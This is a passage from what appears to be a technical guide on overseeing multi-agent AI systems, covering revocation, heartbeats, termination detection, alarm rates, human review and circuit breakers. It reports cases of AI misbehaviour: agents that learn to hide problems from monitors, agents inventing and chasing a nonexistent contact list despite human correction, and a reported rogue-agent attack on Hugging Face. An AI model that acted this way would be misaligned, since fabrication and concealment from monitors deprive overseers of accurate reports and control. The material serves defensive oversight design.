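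The second alternative is a block that overrides a permission without deleting it, so the permission works again when someone lifts the block. A controller could use this to suspend a payer while a clerk makes a phone call. But the block in Bertino and colleagues' model does not extend to rights the user has already passed on, so a suspended payer's sub-agents could keep paying unless the controller blocked them too. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) draws a related distinction between the authority an agent has received and the part it may currently use. It says that a system must specify whether a change further up the chain restricts the agents below before anyone revokes their credentials.

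### Three ways to make a revocation take hold

Once the controller has identified which permissions to withdraw, the gate must stop accepting them. It can verify each request with the controller, accept only permissions that the controller has recently renewed, or check tokens against a list of revoked ones.

Checking an agent's authority at every action ensures that the controller always uses the current record. It also lets the controller test conditions that may have changed since the authority was granted. Ibrahim and Li, for example, describe a delegation that is valid only on secure hardware. But every action then depends on an answer from the controller.

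A lease is authority that ends automatically at a set time unless the controller renews it. *A temporal access control mechanism for database systems* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1996) already described database permissions that were revoked automatically when their time interval expired. The controller revokes a lease by ceasing to renew it. The gate compares the expiry time with its own clock, so it doesn't need a message from the controller for each action. If the gate's clock is two seconds behind, a 30-second lease lasts 32 seconds.

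A revocation list contains the identifiers of tokens that the gate should refuse even though they have not yet expired. The gate downloads the list at intervals and checks each token against its own copy. Liu and colleagues point out that the lists long used for digital certificates can revoke only a whole credential, not a single delegation.

The table compares the three methods for the invoice system, assuming one lease per worker.

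| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Load on the controller | If the gate cannot reach the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at every action | About 1 second | 10 queries a second | The gate gets no answer and must follow a fallback rule |
| 30-second lease | 30 seconds | 40 renewals a minute | All authority ends within 30 seconds |
| List updated every minute | 1 minute | 1 download a minute | Newly revoked tokens work until they expire |

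The load from leases grows with the number of permissions. If each worker held a separate lease for each of five open invoices, the controller would handle 200 renewals a minute. The gate can reduce the risk of relying on an outdated list by refusing all requests once its copy reaches a certain age, which in effect turns the list into a lease.

A sub-agent's lease can outlast the lease of the agent that granted it. Suppose a payer's lease runs until 10:00:30 and, at 10:00:29, the payer gives its sub-agent a new 30-second lease. The sub-agent can then act until 10:00:59, and each further level could add almost another 30 seconds. The controller can prevent this by requiring every lease to end no later than the one above it, a rule that macaroons enforce automatically.

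*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a sub-agent loses its authority unless the agent above it regularly proves that it is still running. This limits how long a sub-agent can continue without its parent, a period the paper calls the zombie window. The limit holds only if the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys are correct.

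### How many effects follow a fault

The delay in the table starts only when someone decides to revoke. Before that, someone or something must notice the fault and choose a response. The number of outward effects after a fault begins is

*effects* = *rate* × (*time to detect* + *time to decide* + *time for revocation to take hold*).

Suppose all 20 workers in the invoice system go wrong but keep their usual combined rate of 10 effects a second. The company takes 60 seconds to notice, and a clerk takes 120 seconds to decide. Each token lasts 15 minutes, and nobody can cancel it early. In the worst case, the controller issues new tokens just before the decision, so the workers continue for another 900 seconds and produce a total of 10 × (60 + 120 + 900) = 10,800 effects.

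| Method | Time to take hold | Effects at worst | Payments among them | Greatest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 900 seconds | 10,800 | 3,240 | $6.48 million |
| List updated every minute | 60 seconds | 2,400 | 720 | $1.44 million |
| 30-second lease | 30 seconds | 2,100 | 630 | $1.26 million |
| Check at every action | 1 second | 1,810 | 543 | $1.09 million |

Replacing the 15-minute token with a 30-second lease avoids up to 8,700 effects. Checking authority at every action instead avoids only 290 more, because the first 1,800 happen before the clerk decides. If the clerk decided in 60 seconds instead of 120, the company would avoid 600 effects with any of the four methods. Effects that occur during detection and decision make up more than half the total when the lease is shorter than 180 seconds, and more than 90% when it is shorter than 20.

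A company that relies on a clerk to withdraw authority gains little from a fast method of revocation, but a fast automatic trigger needs one. If an automatic circuit breaker detects the fault and acts within two seconds, a 30-second lease would still allow 320 effects, while a check at every action would allow 30.

The formula counts every effect, harmful or not, and some of the payments may be correct. The result depends on which agents the fault affects. A single faulty payer makes one payment every two seconds, so under the 30-second lease it could make 105 payments, worth up to $210,000. A compromised agent might work faster than usual, in which case the calculation should use the highest rate the gate allows.

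### When the controller is out of reach

If the gate or an agent loses contact with the controller, nobody can confirm whether a permission is still valid. A system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it.

For payments, the invoice system should fail closed. A ten-minute interruption would delay 1,800 payments, and if the payers can work 20% faster than invoices arrive, they would clear the backlog in about 50 minutes. If the gate failed open, it might release the same payments under permissions that the controller had already revoked. Failing open would also give an attacker with a revoked token a reason to cut the connection.

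Failing closed is not always safer. Ibrahim and Li mention patient monitoring as a use of agents. A monitoring agent that stopped raising alarms whenever it lost its controller could leave nurses unaware that a patient was getting worse. The alarms should continue after the controller is lost, while any change to the patient's treatment waits for a person.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both fail-safe defaults, under which agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, and graceful degradation, under which a system keeps some functions when others fail. A company can follow both by setting a rule for each kind of action:

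| Action | While the controller is out of reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders and delivery records | Continue for up to 15 minutes | Reading changes nothing, though an agent may see records it has lost the right to see |
| Write to the ledger | Continue for up to 5 minutes and mark each entry | Easy to restore |
| Send e-mail | Wait | Hard to correct once read |
| Pay | Wait | Hard to recover once sent |

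The gate and the records system need their own copies of these rules because they cannot receive instructions during an outage. The time limits matter because an outage may last much longer than expected. The ledger limit, for instance, allows at most 1,800 unconfirmed entries.

When the connection returns, the gate must fetch every revocation it missed before it releases the waiting requests. Otherwise it could send a payment at 11:00 under a permission that a clerk withdrew at 10:50.

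## Monitoring agents and knowing when their work has ended

In the example of the faulty workers, earlier detection could have prevented many of the 1,800 outward effects that came before the clerk's decision. To detect faults earlier, the controller needs signals that reveal them and people with time to look at those signals. It also has to know when a task is over, because an agent missing from its records could still be acting.

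### What a controller can observe

Suppose matcher 2 reports that it has compared four of the five orders covered by a credit note. A model wrote that report, so it may be wrong. The harness's own record of tool calls shows whether the matcher opened four order files, and the ledger shows whether four entries changed.

The table ranks the available signals by how much they depend on the agent's own reports, from least to most. A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

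| Signal | Source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effects reported by outside systems | The bank or mail server | Recent events, if the report comes once a day |
| Requests and spending at the effect gate | The gate | Anything that bypasses the gate |
| Tool calls, model calls and tokens | The harness | What a tool does after the call |
| Heartbeats | The harness | An agent that is running but getting nowhere |
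| Messages between agents | The harness records them, but agents write the text | False statements that look ordinary |
| Progress against the plan | The agent, unless code checks the result | Skipped work that the agent reports as done |
| Stated reasoning | The agent's model | Influences that the model does not write down |

This ranking holds only if agents cannot change the records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. It also warns that tools may operate outside the area a company monitors. For example, a translation tool might send an invoice to another company's server, while the harness records only that a matcher called the tool.

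The less reliable signals are most useful when they are checked against the others. The guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. If a payer reports 40 payments and the gate has recorded 43, someone should investigate, even if all 43 were within the payer's limits.

An agent's stated reasoning does not always match what it does, but Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best tools available for understanding the agent's decisions. Training can make it less reliable, because an agent that loses reward whenever a monitor objects to its messages may learn to write messages that hide the problem. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping monitors' scores out of the reward, so if the company trains an orchestrator agent on past disputes, it should not penalise the agent for triggering alarms.

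### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose each worker's harness sends the controller a heartbeat every five seconds, and payer 3's heartbeats stop. The payer may have crashed, its computer may be overloaded, or the network may be delaying its messages. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg trace several impossibility results in distributed computing to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from one that is only "very slow". If there is no limit on how long a message or a step can take, the controller can't be certain that the payer has crashed, however long it waits.

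The controller therefore has to guess, using a timeout. In one scheme described by Chandra and Toueg, each process keeps a list of others it suspects of having crashed. If a heartbeat then arrives from a suspect, the process removes that suspect from the list and waits longer for its heartbeats in future.

A short timeout detects crashes sooner but raises more false suspicions. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measure this tradeoff by the time to detect a crash, the time between mistakes, and the time each mistake lasts. The last two must be measured separately because two detectors can both be right about a healthy process 75% of the time, even though one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long. The more frequent mistakes would be worse for a controller that replaces a worker at every suspicion.

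The usual method restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timeout is 10 seconds and a worker crashes just after sending a heartbeat that takes 20 seconds to arrive, detection takes 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues instead set each deadline from the time the heartbeat is due to be sent. Suppose a worker sends a heartbeat every *η* seconds and the controller allows *δ* seconds for delay. If the worker crashes just after sending one heartbeat, the controller detects the crash *η* + *δ* seconds later, when the deadline for the next one passes. With *η* = 5 and *δ* = 10, detection takes at most 15 seconds, however late the last heartbeat arrives. The basic version needs synchronised clocks.

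The 20 workers send 14,400 heartbeats an hour. Suppose one heartbeat in 1,000 arrives more than 10 seconds late and one in 100,000 arrives more than 60 seconds late.

| Allowance for delay | Longest time to detect a crash | False suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | Up to 14 an hour |
| 60 seconds | 65 seconds | At most about one every 7 hours |

The right choice depends on how much harm a false suspicion would cause. If the controller gives payer 3's case to a new payer while payer 3 is only slow, two agents may try to pay the same invoice. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, that forces a wrongly suspected process to crash, so that the suspicion becomes true. The controller can do something similar by withdrawing payer 3's authority before it appoints the replacement. A false suspicion then leads to some repeated work but not a second payment.

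The harness sends the heartbeats, so they also continue when a model is repeating steps without making progress. Only the subtask's budget will stop such a worker.

### How to tell that delegated work has ended

The controller cannot tell that a task is over by asking each agent in turn whether it is idle, because an agent may receive new work after it answers. Suppose matcher 2 has divided the credit note between two sub-agents, 2a and 2b. The controller asks the matcher and 2a, and both report that they are idle. Then 2b passes 2a another order to compare and becomes idle itself. When the controller asks 2b, 2b also reports that it is idle, so the controller closes the case while 2a is still working.

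Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved this problem for work that starts at one machine and spreads as machines delegate parts of it. Every message that hands over work must eventually produce one signal in return. Each node, which here means the controller or an agent, keeps two counts:

- *C* is the number of messages it has received but not yet answered with a signal.
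- *D* is the number of messages it has sent that have not yet produced a signal.

A node taking part in the work may answer any further message straight away. It must leave the message that first brought it in until last, and may answer that one only when it is idle and every message it sent has been answered (*D* = 0). A node may therefore send an answer if it has more than one message left to answer (*C* > 1), or if it has only one left (*C* = 1), *D* = 0 and it has finished its own work. The work has ended when the controller's *D* returns to zero.

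For the credit note, the counts change as follows:

| Event | Controller *D* | Matcher *C*, *D* | 2a *C* | 2b *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller gives the matcher the subtask | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matcher gives work to 2a and 2b | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2a finishes and signals | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matcher finishes its own part but must wait | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2b finishes and signals | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
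| Matcher signals | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 2b gives 2a another order before it finishes, 2b's own *D* rises to 1. 2b then cannot signal to the matcher until 2a has signalled to 2b, so the controller can no longer close the case too early.

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the controller's count eventually reaches zero if the work ends, and that the work has ended if the count reaches zero. The second proof relies on the message that each node answers last. These messages link all the active nodes into a tree with the controller at its root, so the controller's count cannot be zero while any node is active. The proofs hold for any topology, including loops, and the method requires one signal for every message. The harness should keep the counts, since a model could miscount or wrongly report that it is idle.

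The method fails if a node crashes, because a crashed node never signals. If 2b crashes, the matcher's *D* stays at 1 and the controller waits forever. A timeout would end the wait, but the controller might then treat a slow sub-agent as crashed.

A matcher crash is more dangerous. If the controller stops waiting for the matcher's signal and reduces its own count, the count reaches zero even though 2a and 2b may still be running. They are then orphans, the usual term for sub-agents or tool calls that keep running after whatever started them has stopped. The controller must look up the matcher's sub-agents in its registry and wait for them directly.

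An unregistered sub-agent can also make the count wrong. If 2a starts a helper by running a command and no harness counts the message, every count can reach zero while the helper is still working. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that operators cannot always see the sub-agents that agents start, and recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. The controller should make this comparison before it closes a case and after an emergency shutdown.

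Work can also continue after an agent stops. If a bank has scheduled a payment for tomorrow at an agent's request, the controller should treat that request as an unanswered message until the bank confirms or cancels the payment.

### Why most alarms are false

The invoice system causes 36,000 outward effects an hour. If one in 100,000 is harmful, that is 0.36 an hour, or about one every three hours. Suppose an alarm checks every effect. It has a sensitivity of 99%, so it catches 99% of harmful effects, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it goes off for one harmless effect in 1,000. In an average hour it produces:

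- 0.36 × 0.99 ≈ 0.36 true alarms
- 36,000 × 0.001 ≈ 36 false alarms

Only about 1% of alarms are true. In general, if a share *p* of effects is harmful, the sensitivity is *s* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are true is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would catch one more harmful effect about every 12 days. Reducing false positives helps the reviewers much more:

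| False-positive rate | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 50% |

A second check on the effects the first flagged can have the same result. If it also catches 99% of harmful effects and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones, 1.8 false alarms an hour remain, and about one alarm in six is true. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A comparison with bank or delivery records would therefore make a better second check than another model.

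The controller can also combine alarms from one worker. A payer that has gone completely wrong would probably set off three alarms with its first three payments, within about six seconds. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a healthy worker sets off at least three in a block of ten effects is about one in eight million, or about once every three months at 3,600 such blocks an hour. But false alarms come in clusters, for instance when a supplier changes its invoice format, so the company should measure the rate on real work before letting an automatic rule act on combined alarms. Combining alarms does not help catch a single harmful payment from an otherwise healthy worker.

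### How much people can review

Suppose agents produce 36,000 effects an hour and company policy sends 1% of them to a person for review. If each of those 360 reviews takes 30 seconds, they fully occupy three reviewers, who have no time for breaks or for clearing a backlog. A fourth reviewer could clear a backlog of 120 cases in an hour.

Staffing depends on the time per case as much as on the number of cases. The alarm above goes off only about 36 times an hour, but if a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm to telephone a supplier, those alarms would occupy six people.

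Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers may start to approve cases by reflex, and the only change in the figures would be faster reviews.

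Review by risk tier uses the same people more effectively. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people the ones that are unusual, uncertain or hard to undo. If 60 payments an hour involve a new supplier or an unusually large amount, the invoice system could divide the work like this:

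| Tier | Effects an hour | Human review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: ledger writes | 21,600 | 1 in 1,000 afterwards, 30 seconds each | 0.2 |
| Middle: e-mails and ordinary payments | 14,340 | 1 in 200 afterwards, 30 seconds each | 0.6 |
| High: unusual payments | 60 | All before release, 2 minutes each | 2.0 |

This takes slightly less time than reviewing 1% of everything, but most of that time now goes to payments the company might never recover. The samples in the lower tiers are useful for finding common mistakes. If 1% of ledger writes are wrong, a wrong one will appear in the sample about every five hours, but if only one in 100,000 is wrong, finding one will take more than six months.

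Reviewers may also overlook errors in the cases they review. When 99% of alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 99% of the time. Reid and colleagues recommend planting errors among the cases to test how carefully reviewers look. The company might add 50 payment requests with wrong accounts and count how many the reviewers reject. The gate must recognise these requests and never send them to the bank, even if a reviewer approves them.

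If reviewers catch 40 of the 50, the estimate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The estimate also applies only to errors like those planted, and a reviewer who spots wrong account numbers may still miss a duplicate invoice. Reid and colleagues suggest using real past cases as well. People with enough time establish the right answer to each case, and the company then measures how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload.

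They also recommend reserving some decisions for people, who may otherwise lose the skills they need to check the agents. In the invoice system, clerks could match a few dozen invoices a day themselves, without seeing the matcher's result. Their results would also provide an independent measure of how often matchers are wrong.

### When each agent looks normal

Monitoring each agent separately can miss a fault in the system as a whole. Suppose payments over $2,000 need a clerk's approval, and a supplier splits a bill for $11,400 into six invoices of $1,900. If six agents each pay one invoice, none of them does anything unusual. A monitor would have to add up the payments to each supplier to notice the problem.

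Agents can also reinforce each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Each agent spent more than eight hours searching before a person ended the search.

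Opening a file and looking for missing contacts are both ordinary actions, so monitoring tool calls alone would have revealed little. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have been more useful. The error spread even though the models came from different companies.

The same could happen with the invoice system's supplier notes. If one matcher writes that a supplier "usually delivers the rest later", others may accept short deliveries because of the note and add notes of their own. After a few weeks, the file would contain dozens of notes, all based on one guess. The controller can limit this by labelling each note with its source and regularly checking the notes against delivery records.

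Tests have the same weakness as monitors if they cover only one agent at a time. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found evidence of their involvement only on 20 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that testing agents individually can miss what they can accomplish together. The delay also matters because in a week the invoice system would cause about six million outward effects, compared with 600 in the one minute that the earlier calculation allowed for detection.

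Reid and colleagues recommend testing the complete system in a controlled environment, over many rounds and with deliberate faults. For the invoice system, testers could corrupt a matcher's result, delay a correspondent's reply or remove a sub-agent halfway through a task. They would then check whether the other agents contain the error or spread it.

### Tracing a failure to an agent

After a failure, the company needs to know which agent to suspend and what to repair. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why this can be hard.

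The log of the agents' work may be incomplete. Giving each agent its own identity helps, but the log should also link every handoff to the case and to the previous step. Even then, logs may be too long and repetitive to read, so reviewers need tools to search and summarise them.

Even a complete record may not show which step was decisive. For the $310 overpayment, investigators can test the matcher's role by replacing its result with the correct $930 and rerunning the later steps, with the gate blocking any real payment. If the payer now requests $930, the matcher's error was enough to explain the overpayment. They should repeat the test several times because a model's output varies.

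Sometimes a failure has no decisive step. In the supplier notes example, dozens of small and individually reasonable actions led to the overpayments, and removing any one of the later notes would have changed little. Suspending a single matcher would not help, because the others would still rely on the notes. The company would have to correct the file and recheck every case that used it. Reid and colleagues advise assigning responsibility for such failures in advance, for instance to the system's owner, so that responsibility does not depend on finding one agent to blame.

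## Automatic circuit breakers

In the example of the faulty workers, 1,200 outward effects happened while a clerk was deciding what to do. A circuit breaker removes this delay. It is an automatic rule that suspends an agent, a tool or a link when a measured signal, such as the number of failed calls, crosses a threshold. (Some researchers use the same name for an unrelated technique that interrupts harmful processing inside a model.)

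### Closed, open and half-open

Circuit breakers are older than language-model agents. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising them. They solve a common problem in which a program calls a service on another computer, the service hangs, and the program waits. If many programs wait at once, they run out of resources and fail too. The breaker sits between the program and the service and has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

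| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses it at once | After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker lets a few trial calls through | Success closes the breaker, and failure reopens it |

In Fowler's simplest example, five failures open the breaker and any success resets the count to zero. A breaker can also respond to a failure rate, such as 50%, or have separate thresholds for different errors. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker counts only failures within a set period, so occasional errors don't add up over days. Fowler points out that the calling program still needs a plan for refused calls, such as queuing a credit card authorisation.

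### What to count and what to suspend

Many agent systems leave it to the model to determine how often to retry a failed call, whereas an ordinary program sets this in code. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes three frameworks that leave retries to the model and end the loop only after 25 or 40 steps. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) surveyed 70 agent systems and found that attempts to recover from errors commonly had no formal limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no reliable limit in 47 of them.

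A breaker for agents can count more than errors. The invoice system might use these rules:

| What the breaker counts | Threshold | What it suspends | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed calls to outside systems | 8 in 50 | All outward effects | The breaker, after successful trial calls |
| Identical calls | 3 in one subtask | That tool, for that worker | The controller, when it reassigns the subtask |
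| Requests the gate refuses | 3 for one invoice | The worker and its sub-agents | A clerk |
| Sub-agents started | 10 by one worker | The worker and everything below it | A clerk |
| Money paid | Twice the usual amount in five minutes | All payments | The head of accounts |

A breaker can safely reset itself after an outage, which usually ends without anyone's help. If an attacker may control an agent, a person should investigate before the breaker resets. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) likewise rules out letting a system lift its own persistent halt.

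*MANTA* (2026), a system that adapts its own topology, already has such a breaker. If a tool fails three times in a row, or twice for a search tool, the agent can no longer use tools for that stage of the task. The system drops only that agent's contribution, and the other agents continue.

How much to suspend depends on how far a fault has spread. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a smart-home service. A planning agent had put a wrong entry in a device schedule. An assistant that answered questions and switched a lamp had been using this schedule for 15 seconds when the alarm went off. Another agent, which controlled two other devices, never read the schedule. The table gives averages over five runs.

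| Response to the alarm | Wrong lamp commands carried out | Commands to the other devices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing links | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Pause everything that had used the schedule | 0 | 10 |

Acting on the source alone came too late, because the assistant had already read the schedule. When the alarm went off before the assistant had read it, rejecting the schedule was enough to keep all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. Pausing everything that used the schedule saved only nine of the 45.

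In the invoice system, suspending a faulty matcher would not stop payers from paying the amounts it had already written. The breaker should therefore also hold every unpaid invoice the matcher has handled, which the controller can look up in its records. The breaker should place the hold at the effect gate because *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that agent frameworks' own pause and cancel controls do not always prevent side effects.

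A breaker could also let agents read but not write. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a read-only setting that reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but also reduced the success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate on telecom tasks, which rarely needed writing, stayed at about 75%. A read-only setting would stop almost all useful work in the invoice system, because every invoice requires a ledger entry.

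### Setting the threshold

Suppose the breaker counts calls in consecutive windows of 50. The invoice system makes 10 outward calls a second, so a window lasts five seconds and an hour contains 720 of them. In normal work, 2% of calls fail, or about one per window. If each of *n* calls fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least *k* failures is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

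Now suppose an update makes all 20 workers send bad requests. Outside systems reject a fifth of them and accept the rest.

| Threshold | False trips when 2% of calls fail | Chance of tripping per window when 20% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 50 calls | About two an hour | 98% |
| 8 failures in 50 calls | About one in nine days | 81% |

The higher threshold is better here. It avoids about 55 false trips a day and on average lets through only about 11 more calls per fault, because a breaker that misses the fault in one window will probably trip in the next.

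These figures depend on failures being independent, but real failures often come together. A one-second network interruption that makes ten calls fail in a row would usually trip the breaker at either threshold. If such interruptions happen daily, so will false trips.

If the fault starts just after a window has begun, the first window full of bad requests ends almost 10 seconds later. No clerk has to decide anything, and the gate needs about one second to stop the workers. The formula for effects after a fault then gives a maximum of 10 × (10 + 0 + 1) = 110 outward effects, including 33 payments worth up to $66,000, compared with 1,810 effects when a clerk had to decide. If the breaker misses a window, 50 more effects follow. Stopping may also take longer than a second, since commands to the busiest computer in Zhan and colleagues' main test runs took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile.

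A threshold for the whole system can miss a single bad worker. If every call by one worker fails, that worker adds only two or three failures to each window, and a breaker set to trip at eight failures would take about an hour on average to trip. If each worker had its own breaker, set to trip after four failures in a row, the bad worker's breaker would trip in about eight seconds. These breakers would cause about one false trip a week across all 20 workers. But a worker that fails only 20% of the time would take 26 minutes on average to produce four failures in a row, so the company needs both kinds of breaker.

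### When harmful calls succeed

A breaker that counts errors would not detect a payment of the wrong amount, because the bank confirms it just as it would a correct one. The same problem arises when a tool returns bad data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) injected faults into agents' tools and found that fabricated answers arose when an agent accepted the bad data on first contact, before any retry that a breaker could count.

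The best-documented example is a fault in the automatic order router of the stockbroker Knight Capital, which lost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and new orders activated an obsolete function on that server. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, so it kept trading. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

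Each of those trades succeeded, so a count of failed calls would have stayed low. The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and had no firm-wide exposure limit that automatically blocked further orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Knight's monitoring tool required people to watch it and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

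Knight stayed connected to the market while its staff looked for the cause. One attempted fix removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the obsolete function on them too. The SEC announced in 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

A breaker that cut off Knight's router after 11 seconds would have allowed about 0.4% of the trades, and losses of about $1.9 million if they had built up evenly. A simple count of shares would have exposed the problem because the router repeated one mechanical error thousands of times a second. But an agent's mistakes may be few and varied. A spending limit protects the invoice system from large losses but does little about ordinary errors, such as a $310 overpayment, which would not noticeably change any total.

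### Evasion, overload and unfinished work

An attacker can stay below a per-worker threshold by spreading requests across workers. If a breaker allows each worker two refused requests, hidden text that reaches all 20 workers could cause 40 attempts without tripping it. Replacing a worker might also reset its count. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) prevents this for recovery attempts by using one counter for the whole run that does not reset when an agent's identity changes. The invoice system could similarly count refusals for each worker, for each supplier and for the whole system.

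An open breaker can also overload a neighbouring service. Suppose the readers send three invoices a second, split equally between two scanning services that can each handle two a second. If one service fails and the readers send everything to the other, it becomes overloaded, and retries add to the load until its breaker opens as well. The controller should instead send the working service two invoices a second and queue the rest. After a ten-minute outage, 600 invoices would be waiting, and the two services together could clear them in another ten minutes while keeping up with new ones.

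A breaker may open and close repeatedly if a service is only partly broken. If a service fails 20% of the time, a single trial call has an 80% chance of closing the breaker too early. If closing requires ten successes in a row, this service would pass 11% of the time, while a healthy one with a 2% failure rate would pass 82%. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a cooldown period and returns work to a recovered tool gradually.

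Trial calls are risky when they have effects outside the system. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that a request can take effect even when the reply times out, in which case a simple retry performs the action twice. The invoice system should therefore test the bank's service by requesting an account balance, which moves no money. Before it retries a payment, it should check whether the first attempt went through.

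A halt can leave linked records inconsistent. If a breaker suspends a matcher after it has corrected three of the five ledger entries for a credit note, the supplier's account shows the wrong balance. The controller can avoid this by holding the corrections until all five are ready and writing them together. Reid and colleagues' controls include returning to the last good state, but this works only if someone knows which state was good. Knight's staff, for example, went back to an older version that was worse.

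### Whether a coming halt makes trading worse

Research on stock market trading halts suggests that a circuit breaker might provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model investors who fear being stuck with shares they cannot sell during a halt. In the model, some investors sell earlier, which pushes the price towards the threshold. This is known as the magnet effect.

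The researchers also examined trades in share index futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility and trading increased when the market neared a threshold, as the model predicts. This evidence is not conclusive, because bad news could both push the market towards a threshold and make prices more volatile.

China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the first day, the market reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after reopening from the 15-minute halt (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, earlier draft). Three days later it reached both thresholds again, and the regulator suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

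The comparison with AI agents is weak because the magnet effect depends on traders who foresee a halt and could lose their own money in it. Invoice workers have no money of their own to lose and no obvious reason to rush payments to suppliers before a breaker opens. An orchestrator rewarded in training for closing cases might learn to hurry if it could see the count approaching the threshold, so the company should hide the count from agents.

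The 2017 draft warns that data from a period without breakers can greatly underestimate how often a breaker will trip. For agents, the likely reason is retries. If an agent repeats a refused call and the breaker counts each refusal as a failure, a normal failure rate of 2% could rise once the breaker is in use. The company should therefore measure the rate again after installing the breaker.

### Tests on AI agents

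Few studies have tested circuit breakers on AI agents. *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a preprint from the company that makes the product, reports a test in which a breaker never tripped falsely, always tripped when an agent failed persistently, and cut costs by about 37%. Persistent failure is the easiest kind to detect, so this result is weak evidence that breakers work for other uses.

A larger test of the product's checks on handoffs between agents covered 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, with deliberate errors in the data. The checks halted 94 runs, and 35 of those halts were false alarms caused by defects in the checks. When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with the checks than without them. The first version of the paper had reported gains in all six, partly because some of its scoring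 treated any early halt as a success.

A company can find such defects before they interrupt real work. *Maat* has a mode that records what it would have stopped but lets the run continue. The invoice system could run a new breaker this way for a few weeks while clerks check each recorded trip.

### Redirecting an agent instead of halting it

A gate can steer an agent towards a safe action instead of halting it, as in the price negotiations, where the gate revised bad offers.

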